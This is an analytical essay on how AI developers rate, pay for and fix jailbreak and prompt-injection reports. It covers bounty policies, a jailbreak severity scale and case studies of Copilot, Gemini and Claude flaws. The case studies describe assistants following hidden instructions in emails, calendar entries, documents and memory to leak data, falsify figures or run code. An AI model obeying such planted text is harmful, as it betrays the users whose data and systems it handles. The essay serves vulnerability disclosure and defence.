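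OpenAI's promises for safety reports are less clear. The announcement describes what the company will pay for but doesn't commit it to fixing anything. SecurityWeek reports that the safety programme follows the security programme's rules with several additions, so the promise to fix validated vulnerabilities may carry over. But the safety programme is meant for problems that may not count as vulnerabilities. OpenAI could therefore pay for a report about a hijacked agent, agree that the harm was serious, and leave the agent unchanged without clearly breaking that promise.

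Google's older abuse rules set payments for reports but don't promise fixes. Google explains that a security vulnerability requires a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often part of a useful feature, and it would rather limit the damage people can do with the feature than switch it off. That is sensible for fake reviews on Google Maps, since people want Google to keep reviews. But for an assistant that can send email, the same reasoning could justify keeping a dangerous ability because users like it.

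In *Expanding Transparency*, a post about its main reward programme, Google makes a general pledge to respond promptly and to fix reported vulnerabilities "in a sensible timeframe", whatever their severity. The pledge is part of its approach to coordinated disclosure, which it has said also applies to generative AI. In the first year of its AI bounty, Google received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of its other programmes. The figure doesn't show how many valid flaws Google left alone, because some of the reports that led to no change were surely mistaken or out of scope.

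Outsiders may soon be able to check a few of these decisions. Google plans to automatically publish reports submitted to its main programme from 1 December 2026 if they earn at least $10,000, 30 days after the flaw is fixed. It hasn't made clear whether this includes the AI programme. If it does, a model theft report that earned the base reward of $5,000 would fall below the minimum, and a report of a flaw that Google never fixed wouldn't be published automatically, however much it earned.

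## Can jailbreaks be ranked by severity?

Most published policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them before anyone rates them, and Microsoft puts harmful text in a category without severity levels. Jailbreaks are awkward to rate because they have no immediate victim. When hidden text makes Maria's assistant leak a spreadsheet, an analyst can ask whose data it was and how sensitive. In a chatbot jailbreak, the attacker is the user, and the answer harms nobody until he uses it. Kumari's *Explained* cites Microsoft's view that the consequences depend on what the safeguards were meant to prevent. The same trick might get a rude limerick out of one model and a plan for attacking a hospital's network out of another.

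Companies also point out that they can't fix jailbreaks for good, but that is a weak reason for refusing to rate a particular one. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof is a good reason not to promise a jailbreak-proof model, but a company can still block a technique it knows about. Software companies can't remove every bug either, yet they rate the ones people report.

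Some organisations have tried to rate jailbreaks anyway. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, scores them from 0 to 10 with a formula set out in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose products the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT is the share of tested subjects on which it works, and FD measures the quality of the harmful output. 0DIN counts at most 5 vendors and 31 models, so a jailbreak that works perfectly on every subject but affects only one model scores about 6.5. The formula doesn't account for whether the attacker could have got the same output elsewhere. That question was central to a dispute between a developer and the US government in June 2026.

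### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June 2026. Its sister model, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is Anthropic's account of what happened next. Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls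 on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Anthropic and the administration had no common way to describe how serious the bypass was. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the Washington think tank CNAS wrote while the model was offline, Anthropic called the bypass a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had received only verbal evidence. The administration stressed that a highly credible partner had reported it. A reporter's credibility is a good reason to believe that a jailbreak exists, but it doesn't show how much harm the jailbreak could do.

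Anthropic later tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who had reviewed parts of the report, also thought the behaviour was ordinary defensive work. In comments Willison (2026) quoted, she argued that Anthropic couldn't remove the capability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

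Anthropic trained a new classifier even though it considered the jailbreak minor. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. The jailbreak's severity, as Anthropic judged it, would hardly have justified making the product worse in this way, but getting the model back online might have.

When Anthropic announced the model's return, it said it was drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early version in the first days of July.

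### Four scores and a sum

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Whoever rates a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or models can do as much | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
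| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many distinct tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

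The rater first scores capability gain from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, the jailbreak is CJS-0 (Informational) and the rating stops there. Otherwise, the rater adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Adding the scores is more defensible if each point stands for a multiplication. For example, if one more point on any axis doubles the danger, a jailbreak whose total is three points higher is eight times as dangerous (2 × 2 × 2). This resembles Lipner's definition of risk as a product. It also explains the special rule for zero, since the product is zero if the attacker gains nothing, however easy the jailbreak is to find. A zero for discoverability only means that the technique is hard to get, so the rating can continue.

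The most and least severe jailbreaks are easy to rank. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off the model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a harmless SQL injection exercise like those in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

The order is more debatable in between. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, and compare two invented jailbreaks:

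| Jailbreak | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After months of work, a researcher gets an expert-level attack on one product and tells only the developer | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| A prompt posted on a forum gives beginners slight help with many kinds of attack | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |

The forum prompt ranks as far more severe than the researcher's attack. That ranking may be right if thousands of people use the prompt, but the researcher's attack would be worse if the product ran power stations and a hostile government found the same technique.

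Anthropic handles such cases by letting the developer raise the final level above the one set by the total, but never lower it. One reason to raise it is that an output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Another is that the jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other open findings, which is similar to Microsoft's combination rule for Windows. The developer could therefore raise the level of the researcher's jailbreak but not lower that of the forum prompt. Sullivan built the same one-way rule into his bug-tracking software.

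A developer who wants a low rating can still dispute the scores, and capability gain is the obvious target because a zero there settles the rating. Some of these disputes are about checkable facts. For example, Anthropic lowers the score when an expert has to sort good output from bad. If a jailbroken model lists 50 suspected flaws, each takes an hour to check, and only two are real, the attacker needs 25 hours of expert work for each real flaw. A tester can measure whether an ordinary scanner would have done better.

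### Severity or risk?

Only two of the axes measure how much an attacker gains. Ease of weaponization and discoverability estimate how soon and how often somebody will use the jailbreak, so a CJS level is closer to risk in Lipner's sense than to severity.

A practical advantage of scoring ease by degrees is that unreliable jailbreaks still get a rating. Under CJS, a jailbreak that needs many retries gets fewer points for ease, whereas OpenAI's safety programme rejects agent attacks that succeed less than half the time.

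Discoverability is odder because it depends partly on what the researcher does. A difficult technique scores 0 if she reports it in confidence and the maximum if she posts it online. A jailbreak is more urgent once it is public, but if a developer paid by CJS level, a researcher who kept her technique confidential could earn less than one whose technique leaked before it was rated.

Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, the bounty platform, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review. Ways to make Claude reveal its system prompt are out of scope because Anthropic publishes its system prompts. Anthropic doesn't mention payment in either of its announcements about the scale. When it listed a bug bounty among its safeguards in a May 2025 report, it was paying for universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of forbidden behaviour. The new programme also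 accepts narrower jailbreaks, so Anthropic needed a way to tell the serious ones from the trivial ones.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, logging software used in many Java programs. Red Hat, a software company with its own four-level severity scale, calls Log4Shell the "poster child" of a Critical flaw because an attacker could run code on a system and take it over without anyone clicking anything.

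Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have given attackers something enormously valuable and received a high rating. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability. The rating therefore stops at CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

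Log4Shell is as severe as it was in 2021, since an attacker can still take over an unpatched server just as completely. The jailbreak now adds less because the attacker no longer needs it.

Anthropic can therefore claim to apply a consistent rule, which is to compare the jailbreak with the tools available on the day of the assessment. The rating changes because those tools have changed. This differs from relaxing a bug bar before a deadline, because an attacker does care whether a free scanner would give him the same result. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise warns that a capability that is advanced today may become common defensive practice.

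The drawback is that a rating goes out of date. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for CVSS 4.0, puts the qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time in its Base metrics and things that change in a separate Threat group. A CJS level combines both, so "CJS-3" means little without a date and a list of the tools the rater used for comparison.

Ratings can also rise. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a powerful new method of finding jailbreaks in February 2026, and that in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in only six hours. If such methods spread, a technique that once took specialists months to find will become easier to discover. Its score for ease of discovery will then rise, while better scanners and rival models reduce its capability gain.

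Anthropic uses the same moving baseline to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. The classifiers are supposed to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. Looking for easier ones counts as "low-risk dual use", and Anthropic expects to allow many of those requests. It still blocks a large share of them so that fewer dangerous requests get through by mistake. If a rival releases a stronger model, behaviour that counted as a valid jailbreak in May might therefore be acceptable in June.

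### When every model has the same hole

The baseline causes a more serious problem if the other tools are also models that somebody could fix. Suppose three companies each sell a model that can write the same dangerous attack program after a jailbreak, and no other tool can. Each company could compare its model with the other two, find no capability gain and rate its own jailbreak CJS-0. Attackers would keep all three sources, even though the capability would disappear if all three companies fixed their models.

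Anthropic's draft invites this reasoning because it compares a jailbreak with "comparable publicly deployed resources", and the company's June announcement explicitly counts other, weaker AI models among them. A better baseline might leave out anything attackers can get only through a similar jailbreak of another company's model. It would still include scanners and already downloaded models, because no developer can take those back. A central body could also rate the three jailbreaks as a single finding.

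0DIN's formula, by contrast, raises the score as a technique affects more vendors. This accounts for the danger of a shared weakness, but it would also give a high score to a technique that only got thirty models to repeat a tutorial. Neither approach is enough alone, because the rater has to know both how much the attacker gains and how many developers would have to act to remove that gain.

The comparison is also open to dispute, because the developer chooses which rival models to test, how many attempts each one gets, and how much help a tester may give it. Anthropic tested at least eight models on the Fable 5 demonstration, and it is hard to attribute their unanimous result to a convenient choice of models. If two had succeeded after fifty attempts each, the score would have depended on how someone defined "widely available".

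### Jailbreaks without a patch

One reason Anthropic raises a jailbreak's severity level is the lack of a near-term mitigation, for example when the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. Google and OpenAI exclude reports for much the same reason.

Anthropic's version makes more sense as a measure of harm. A jailbreak that stays open for six months gives attackers about ninety times as long to use it as one the developer blocks in two days, and the technique will probably spread in the meantime. A jailbreak that is harder to fix should therefore get a higher rating.

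A company that doesn't want to pay for reports of unfixable problems could still rate such a jailbreak as CJS-3, say, and pay nothing.

"No near-term mitigation" has to mean that the developer can't soon block the particular jailbreak technique. Anthropic thinks that no developer can make a model fully robust to jailbreaks, so if the clause meant that no complete fix exists, every jailbreak would qualify.

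### Who should do the rating?

Resilient Cyber calls the four criteria a solid foundation but thinks the scale will repeat some of CVSS's failures. Its main complaint is that the criteria leave out how the model is deployed. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less alarming than a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live servers, even if the technique is identical.

This is a fair point about agents, but it weakens CJS less than it seems to. CJS concerns people who want to use a model's knowledge and skill for attacks elsewhere, and they can choose the most capable product. When the harm comes from the agent's own access, an attacker usually needs to get instructions to it, and Microsoft's ratings for prompt injection already depend on what the injection lets the attacker take or do. Neither approach clearly covers an employee who jailbreaks their own company's agent.

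Resilient Cyber also objects to developers owning a scale that rates their own models, and would prefer a body such as OWASP to run it. OWASP is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers poisoning and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks. The author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges his stake in the answer. The concern is still reasonable, because the zero rule favours Anthropic in the dispute that led to the scale. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Fable 5 bypass would probably be CJS-0, and the government would have taken a model offline over something the scale treats as informational.

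CNAS had proposed a different arrangement four days before the controls ended. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and judge its severity by universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly match breadth, capability gain and discoverability. Depth is new, and measures whether a jailbreak survives only one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task in which the model acts as an agent. It is a useful addition because a serious cyberattack can take many steps, though Anthropic would capture some of it under breadth.

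Government testing would also help with the baseline. An agency with access to every major model could notice that three companies had the same vulnerability, whereas each company would see the others' only as a reason to rate its own at zero. But officials have their own interests, and in June they acted while the severity was still in dispute.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four components that closely resemble Anthropic's: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Each component has a score from 0 to 3.

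The Forum groups the first two under severity and the last two under likelihood, which is clearer than calling all of them severity. It then adds the two groups for a final rating from low to critical, so a reader who sees only that rating can't tell a harmful jailbreak from a likely one.

Capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling on the rest of the score. The ceiling presumably prevents cases like the forum prompt, which reached 13 points mostly because it was easy and well known. For scope, a jailbreak scores 0 if it works for one action or target and nobody can adapt it, and 3 if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of attack.

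The baseline still changes. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak adds nothing unless it makes a better attack than the one for sale. But the Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that developers should handle it under their usual policies and ordinary security ratings. That partly answers the worry about three companies excusing one another, since a score of zero no longer determines whether anyone acts.

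The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. The largest developers support it, which should reduce the number of competing scales. The framework doesn't resolve Resilient Cyber's objection, because the Forum's members would still be rating their own models.

### What a level commits a developer to

Anthropic says it will use the scale to calibrate its response to new jailbreaks. Its firmest promise is to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for jailbreaks in the most severe class as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

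Its example of that class is a jailbreak that somebody is actively using to devastate power grids or banking systems. None of the four axes measures active use. A jailbreak could score the maximum on all four before anyone had used it in an attack, and it isn't clear whether the promise would apply then or only once the attacks had begun. Measuring exploitation directly, as SSVC does, would have avoided the confusion.

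Anthropic could meet its promise of "preliminary mitigations" by making a classifier stricter for a week, and the promise sets no date for a complete fix. The June announcement sets no deadline for jailbreaks below the most severe class. It promises to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks but doesn't tie that word to a CJS level.

The scale has no fix threshold, which a severity table needs to work as a bug bar. It would be easy to add one, for example by requiring developers to block CJS-4 jailbreaks within a day and CJS-3 jailbreaks within a week unless a named executive approves an exception. The threshold would also need a rule for the moving baseline, because a developer that missed the deadline for a CJS-3 jailbreak could wait for a rival's next release and rate the jailbreak again in the hope of a lower rating.

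## What happens when real reports meet the criteria?

For many outside researchers, a severity rating first matters when they ask to be paid. In October 2023, Microsoft opened a bounty for AI flaws with awards of up to $15,000. The bounty first covered the AI features of the Bing search engine and later moved to Copilot, Microsoft's brand of AI assistants. Microsoft uses the AI bug bar to decide which reports qualify, then bases the award on the severity, the type of flaw and the quality of the report.

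### Which Copilot flaws earn money?

Until February 2025, a Copilot flaw had to be rated Critical or Important to earn an award from Microsoft. Microsoft then added Moderate flaws, saying that they too "can have significant implications" for Copilot's security and reliability, but Low flaws still earn nothing. It also began to rate Copilot reports under its severity table for online services, so researchers could also look up the severity of ordinary web flaws in Copilot.

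The change did less for researchers who report prompt injection than the announcement suggests. The AI bug bar has no Moderate row for prompt injection, so a researcher could benefit only if an analyst downgraded an Important flaw to Moderate because it was hard to exploit. Microsoft also promised up to $5,000 for Moderate flaws, but its 2026 award table limits that amount to two kinds of ordinary software flaw. Moderate flaws specific to AI earn at most $1,000.

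The awards for AI flaws have fallen sharply. Prompt injection belongs to the category that Microsoft calls inference manipulation, and Microsoft offered much more for it in December 2024 than it does now:

| Severity of inference manipulation | Award in December 2024 | Award in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | $12,000 to $30,000 | $2,000 to $8,000 |
| Important | $4,000 to $12,000 | $1,250 to $4,000 |
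| Moderate | $0 | $250 to $1,000 |
| Low | $0 | $0 |

The range within each level reflects the quality of the report. A Critical code injection in Copilot earns up to $30,000, almost four times as much as an equally severe prompt injection. Perhaps prompt injections are easier to find, so Microsoft doesn't need to offer as much. Microsoft pays the highest award for which a report qualifies, so a researcher can sometimes earn more if her report also fits another category. The image attack on Maria would also count as information disclosure, which earns up to $12,000.

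Microsoft excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. If Maria gets her own assistant to ignore its instructions, her report doesn't qualify. This exclusion is close to a severity judgement, since the attack leaves nobody else worse off.

Another exclusion covers types of flaw "for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations", regardless of the harm they could cause. A researcher might find a new way to hide text in an email that attackers could use to steal salaries, and Microsoft could decline to pay because its engineers are already working on defenses against hidden text in general. The bounty page doesn't list the types of flaw under investigation, so researchers can't check before they start.

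Both exclusions affect only the payment. If a report earns no award but leads to a fix, Microsoft may still publicly thank the researcher, so it expects to fix some flaws without paying for them.

The outcome also depends on the product. The Copilot programme covers the consumer versions, while Maria's assistant is more like Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office version. Microsoft ran a separate bounty for that product from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to researchers taking part in a hacking event. It paid nothing for Moderate flaws, flaws that Microsoft addressed only by changing its documentation, or flaws in agents that users had built insecurely.

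A participant who reported the image attack on 10 March could have earned up to $8,000 from this programme, while a non-participant would have earned nothing from it. Microsoft would have had just as much reason to fix the flaw in either case.

An outside researcher might still have been paid under another scheme. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft was extending its bounties to all its products under a policy it calls "In Scope By Default". According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, the policy helped raise Microsoft's total awards from $17 million to more than $20 million in a year, and the number of researchers paid from 344 to 562. Those figures cover all Microsoft's products, not just AI.

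### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak. The flaw closely resembles the attack on Maria. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reported that an attacker only had to send the victim an email with hidden instructions. Copilot read the email, searched internal files for sensitive data and concealed where its instructions had come from. The victim didn't have to click anything.

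Microsoft already had defences against this kind of attack. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attackers' email had to get past several in turn, including a classifier that looks for prompt injections and a filter that removes links.

Microsoft's advisory classified the flaw as critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The AI bug bar gives the same rating to zero-click theft of another user's data. The flaw received a CVE number, CVE-2025-32711, and its entry in the public database GCVE (2025) shows a CVSS score of 9.3 (Critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (High) from NIST. Both agreed that the attack was easy, needed nothing from the victim and caused a serious loss of confidentiality. But Microsoft also assumed that the damage extends beyond Copilot and that the attacker can alter some data, while NIST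 assumed neither.

The fix took five months. Adir Gruss, Aim's technology chief, told Goldman that this was "on the (very) high side". Microsoft attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May. Gruss said the flaw was so new that it took time to find the right teams and explain it to them. Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting the problem "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". CISA's June 2025 assessment in the same database entry also records no known exploitation.

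EchoLeak is the clearest case of the AI bug bar working as published. The attack matched a row rated Critical, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Despite the rating, the fix wasn't quick, and Gruss doubted that EchoLeak would be the last flaw of its kind. Like David C, he blamed the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and he thought a lasting remedy would require either separate controls or a redesign.

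### Three more Copilot flaws

Varonis, another security company, reported a flaw called Reprompt to Microsoft on 31 August 2025. If a victim clicked a genuine Copilot link containing a hidden prompt, the attacker's server could keep sending Copilot questions even after the victim closed the window. Harper's *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed* dates the patch to 13 January 2026. Neither company reported any real attacks. Because the attack needed a click, it would be rated Important under the AI bug bar, one level below EchoLeak.

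Varonis also found CoSnitch, partly by asking Copilot questions about itself. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes a crafted link that made Copilot run a prompt automatically and send out data from connected applications. CoSnitch could also plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when the victim asked Copilot to summarise a web page. Varonis told TechRadar (*Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*) that these instructions would survive a password change.

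The memory attack is much like the false note in the memory of Maria's assistant, and the AI bug bar has no clear rating for that note. Companies are already trying a milder version. Microsoft found that 31 companies had hidden more than 50 different prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, instructing assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

The remaining flaw concerns Copilot in Word. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) describes how Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document in small white text. When Copilot used the document as a source for a new report, it halved every financial figure and copied the hidden instructions into the report. A colleague who then used that report as a source would get false figures too, but would no longer have the original document to trace them to. The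 instructions can't spread by themselves, because somebody has to ask Copilot to draft or edit something at each step.

Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March 2026. It blocked the wording of Måløy's prompt and replaced the underlying model with a newer one. Måløy changed his instructions and got the attack working again. It still worked when he published on 28 July, 144 days after his report.

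The Word flaw is hard to rate. On a literal reading, halving the figures only manipulates the output, so it is a content-related issue with no severity rating. But Copilot also writes hidden instructions into a file without the user's knowledge, which could count as an action the user didn't intend. The Hacker News found no CVE number or separate Microsoft advisory for the flaw. Microsoft still tried to stop the attack, so a flaw can get a response even when its rating is unclear.

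Måløy argues that blocking particular prompts can't remove the weakness, because the model has to read text that an attacker controls. Microsoft says its classifiers help block high-risk prompts, though they may not be available everywhere in Copilot.

| Flaw | What the victim does | Reported | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Nothing | January 2025 | Fixed by June 2025 | About five months |
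| Reprompt | Clicks a link | 31 August 2025 | Fixed on 13 January 2026 | 135 days |
| CoSnitch | Opens a link or summarises a web page | December 2025 | Fixed in August 2026 | About eight months |
| Word | Drafts or edits with an infected source | March 2026 | Still worked on 28 July 2026 | At least 144 days |

The Critical flaw took slightly longer to fix than the one that needed a click, but four publicised cases can't show that severity has no effect on Microsoft's speed, especially as the repairs may have differed a lot in difficulty. The cases do suggest that researchers should expect to wait months even when Microsoft agrees with them. Gruss's explanation that the problem was new is less convincing for CoSnitch, which Varonis reported almost a year after EchoLeak.

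### The Copilot reports that Microsoft closed

A week before Microsoft patched Reprompt, the engineer John Russell published four findings about Copilot. Microsoft had closed his reports because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to the security blog HackingPassion. He had revealed the system prompt through direct and indirect prompt injection, and had run commands in Copilot's sandbox. He had also evaded a restriction on upload file types by encoding a file in base64, which represents any file as plain text.

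Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026), a Japanese account of the dispute, carries Microsoft's reply that it had assessed these reports against its published criteria. The company put reports out of scope when, for example, nobody had crossed a security boundary, the effects were confined to the reporter's own environment, or the exposed information needed only low privileges to access. It didn't say which reasons applied to which of Russell's findings.

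Some reports are fairly easy to match to the criteria. The AI bug bar excludes leaks of system prompts, and running a command in a sandbox doesn't hurt anybody unless the attacker escapes the sandbox or reaches another user's data.

The upload restriction is more debatable. One researcher agreed with Russell that it was a vulnerability because anyone could get around it. Others saw it as inadequate input checking, which they still considered a flaw, but they thought it was wrong to demand a repair for each example. Microsoft's decision to close the report makes sense if the trick only let Russell show Copilot one of his own files, but not if an attacker could use it to send a dangerous file to someone else or damage the server that reads it.

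Microsoft is more generous with Windows, where it may pay for a bypass of a defence-in-depth feature even though it hasn't promised to fix it. Knowing how a defence fails is useful even before anyone has combined the failure with a serious attack, and Russell's upload trick is arguably useful in the same way. A bounty that pays only for demonstrated impact encourages researchers to keep such a trick private until they find a harmful use for it.

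Tenable had a different problem after finding that a filename could contain a prompt injection for GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant owned by Microsoft. It took four weeks to get the report to someone who would assess it, according to the timeline in *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*. Tenable contacted GitHub on 9 July 2025, but GitHub insisted on a report through HackerOne, which Tenable said it couldn't use. On 6 August, Tenable noticed that the assistant had become open source and that its new instructions were to send reports to MSRC, which opened a case the same day.

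The vendor decided that the finding wasn't a security issue because Workspace Trust should prevent the attack. Workspace Trust is a code editor feature that asks users whether they trust the files in a folder. It is a reasonable defence if the developer says no, but a developer who agrees to let the editor work with the code in the folder may not know that the assistant can take instructions from a file's name.

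### Hidden characters in Gemini

On 18 September 2025, the security company FireTail told Google that its assistant Gemini would follow instructions written in invisible characters. These characters are part of Unicode, the standard that gives every letter and symbol a number, and hiding text in them is called ASCII smuggling. A person sees an ordinary calendar entry, while the model also receives the hidden words.

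The researcher was Viktor Markopoulos of FireTail. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, written under the name vict0ni, he showed a calendar entry titled "Meeting" that Gemini read out as "Meeting. It is optional." He could also replace the description, the link and the organiser's name, and in one test he made the invitation appear to Gemini to come from Barack Obama. Gemini read the invitation even if the victim hadn't accepted it.

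Google replied that it would take no action. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, the company said the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning it works by deceiving a person, and that a change "would not make our users less prone to such attacks".

Google has a point that anyone who can send an invitation can also write a visible lie in it, but the hidden version is much more convincing. Suppose a stranger invites Maria to a meeting. Her calendar shows the stranger's address, but her assistant tells her that the finance director organised the meeting and reads out the stranger's link. Maria could discover the trick by checking her calendar, but she uses the assistant to avoid doing that. Microsoft's older tables give spoofing a severity, even though it also works by deceiving people.

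According to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*, FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the hidden characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek didn't. This doesn't prove that the flaw is severe, but it suggests that Google, which refused to fix it, could have blocked the trick without making Gemini much less useful.

Some coverage made the flaw sound worse than the tests had shown. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) warned in its headline that Gemini could send a user's sensitive information to a stranger. The tests in Markopoulos's write-up changed what Gemini told the user and didn't steal any data.

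Weeks after FireTail's report, Google opened the AI programme that pays up to $5,000 for phishing enablement. An assistant that reads out an attacker's link under a colleague's name comes quite close to that. But the programme also excludes prompt injections that only change what the model writes, so its written rules would have let Google either accept or refuse the report.

### Claude's desktop extensions

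Users of Anthropic's Claude desktop application can install extensions that connect the model to other software. The extensions use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for such connections. One extension might read a calendar and another might run commands on the computer.

In February 2026, the security company LayerX published an attack that combined the two. A researcher asked Claude to check his latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to download and run some code, and Claude did so. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* points out that the text was not hidden. Anyone who could add an event to a victim's calendar might therefore be able to take over the victim's computer. LayerX said the flaw affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users, and gave it a CVSS score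 of 10.0, the maximum.

Anthropic declined to fix the zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions because it "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the set of attacks the product is designed to resist. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes the company's explanation that users choose which tools to run and grant them permissions. A spokesperson added that the victim must have deliberately installed the tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts". Anthropic recommended the same caution with these tools as with other third-party software.

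The security company Geordie AI supports part of this defence. It notes that Claude's desktop application can't run code by default, so the user must have enabled both the calendar connection and the tool that runs commands.

Roy Paz of LayerX replied that AI tools need deep access to be useful, but their makers don't consider themselves responsible when an attacker abuses that access. He wants the industry to agree on who is responsible for each layer of security. LayerX also argues that calendar text should not reach a tool that runs code unless the user has agreed to this at least once.

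LayerX's best argument is that a user can agree to two extensions separately without agreeing to what they make possible together. Suppose Maria installs the calendar extension in March to help with meetings, and the command tool in June to help with a spreadsheet program. She has agreed to each, and may even have switched off the confirmation messages, but nobody has asked her whether strangers who send her invitations may run programs on her computer. Under Microsoft's combination rule for Windows, reviewers would consider what an attacker can do with the two together.

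LayerX was still too confident in scoring the flaw 10.0. That score assumes that the victim does nothing, although the attack begins with a vague request to Claude. If an assessor counts that request as user interaction, CVSS version 3.1 gives 9.6. An assessor being generous to Anthropic might also rate the attack as highly complex because it depends on the victim's choice of extensions. The score would then fall to 8.3, which is still High.

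Anthropic acknowledged a Medium-severity flaw in its coding tool, Claude Code, but turned away a report of one that could give an attacker control of the whole computer. The Claude Code flaw, CVE-2026-21852, could reveal a user's secret access key when the user opened a malicious project. Its CVSS score is only 5.3, and Xcitium's *From AI to RCE* cites a statement from Anthropic explaining how it worked. Different assessors scored the two flaws, so the gap between their scores isn't exact. But consent explains the different treatment better than severity does, because a person who opens a project has agreed to much less than one who installs a tool for running commands.

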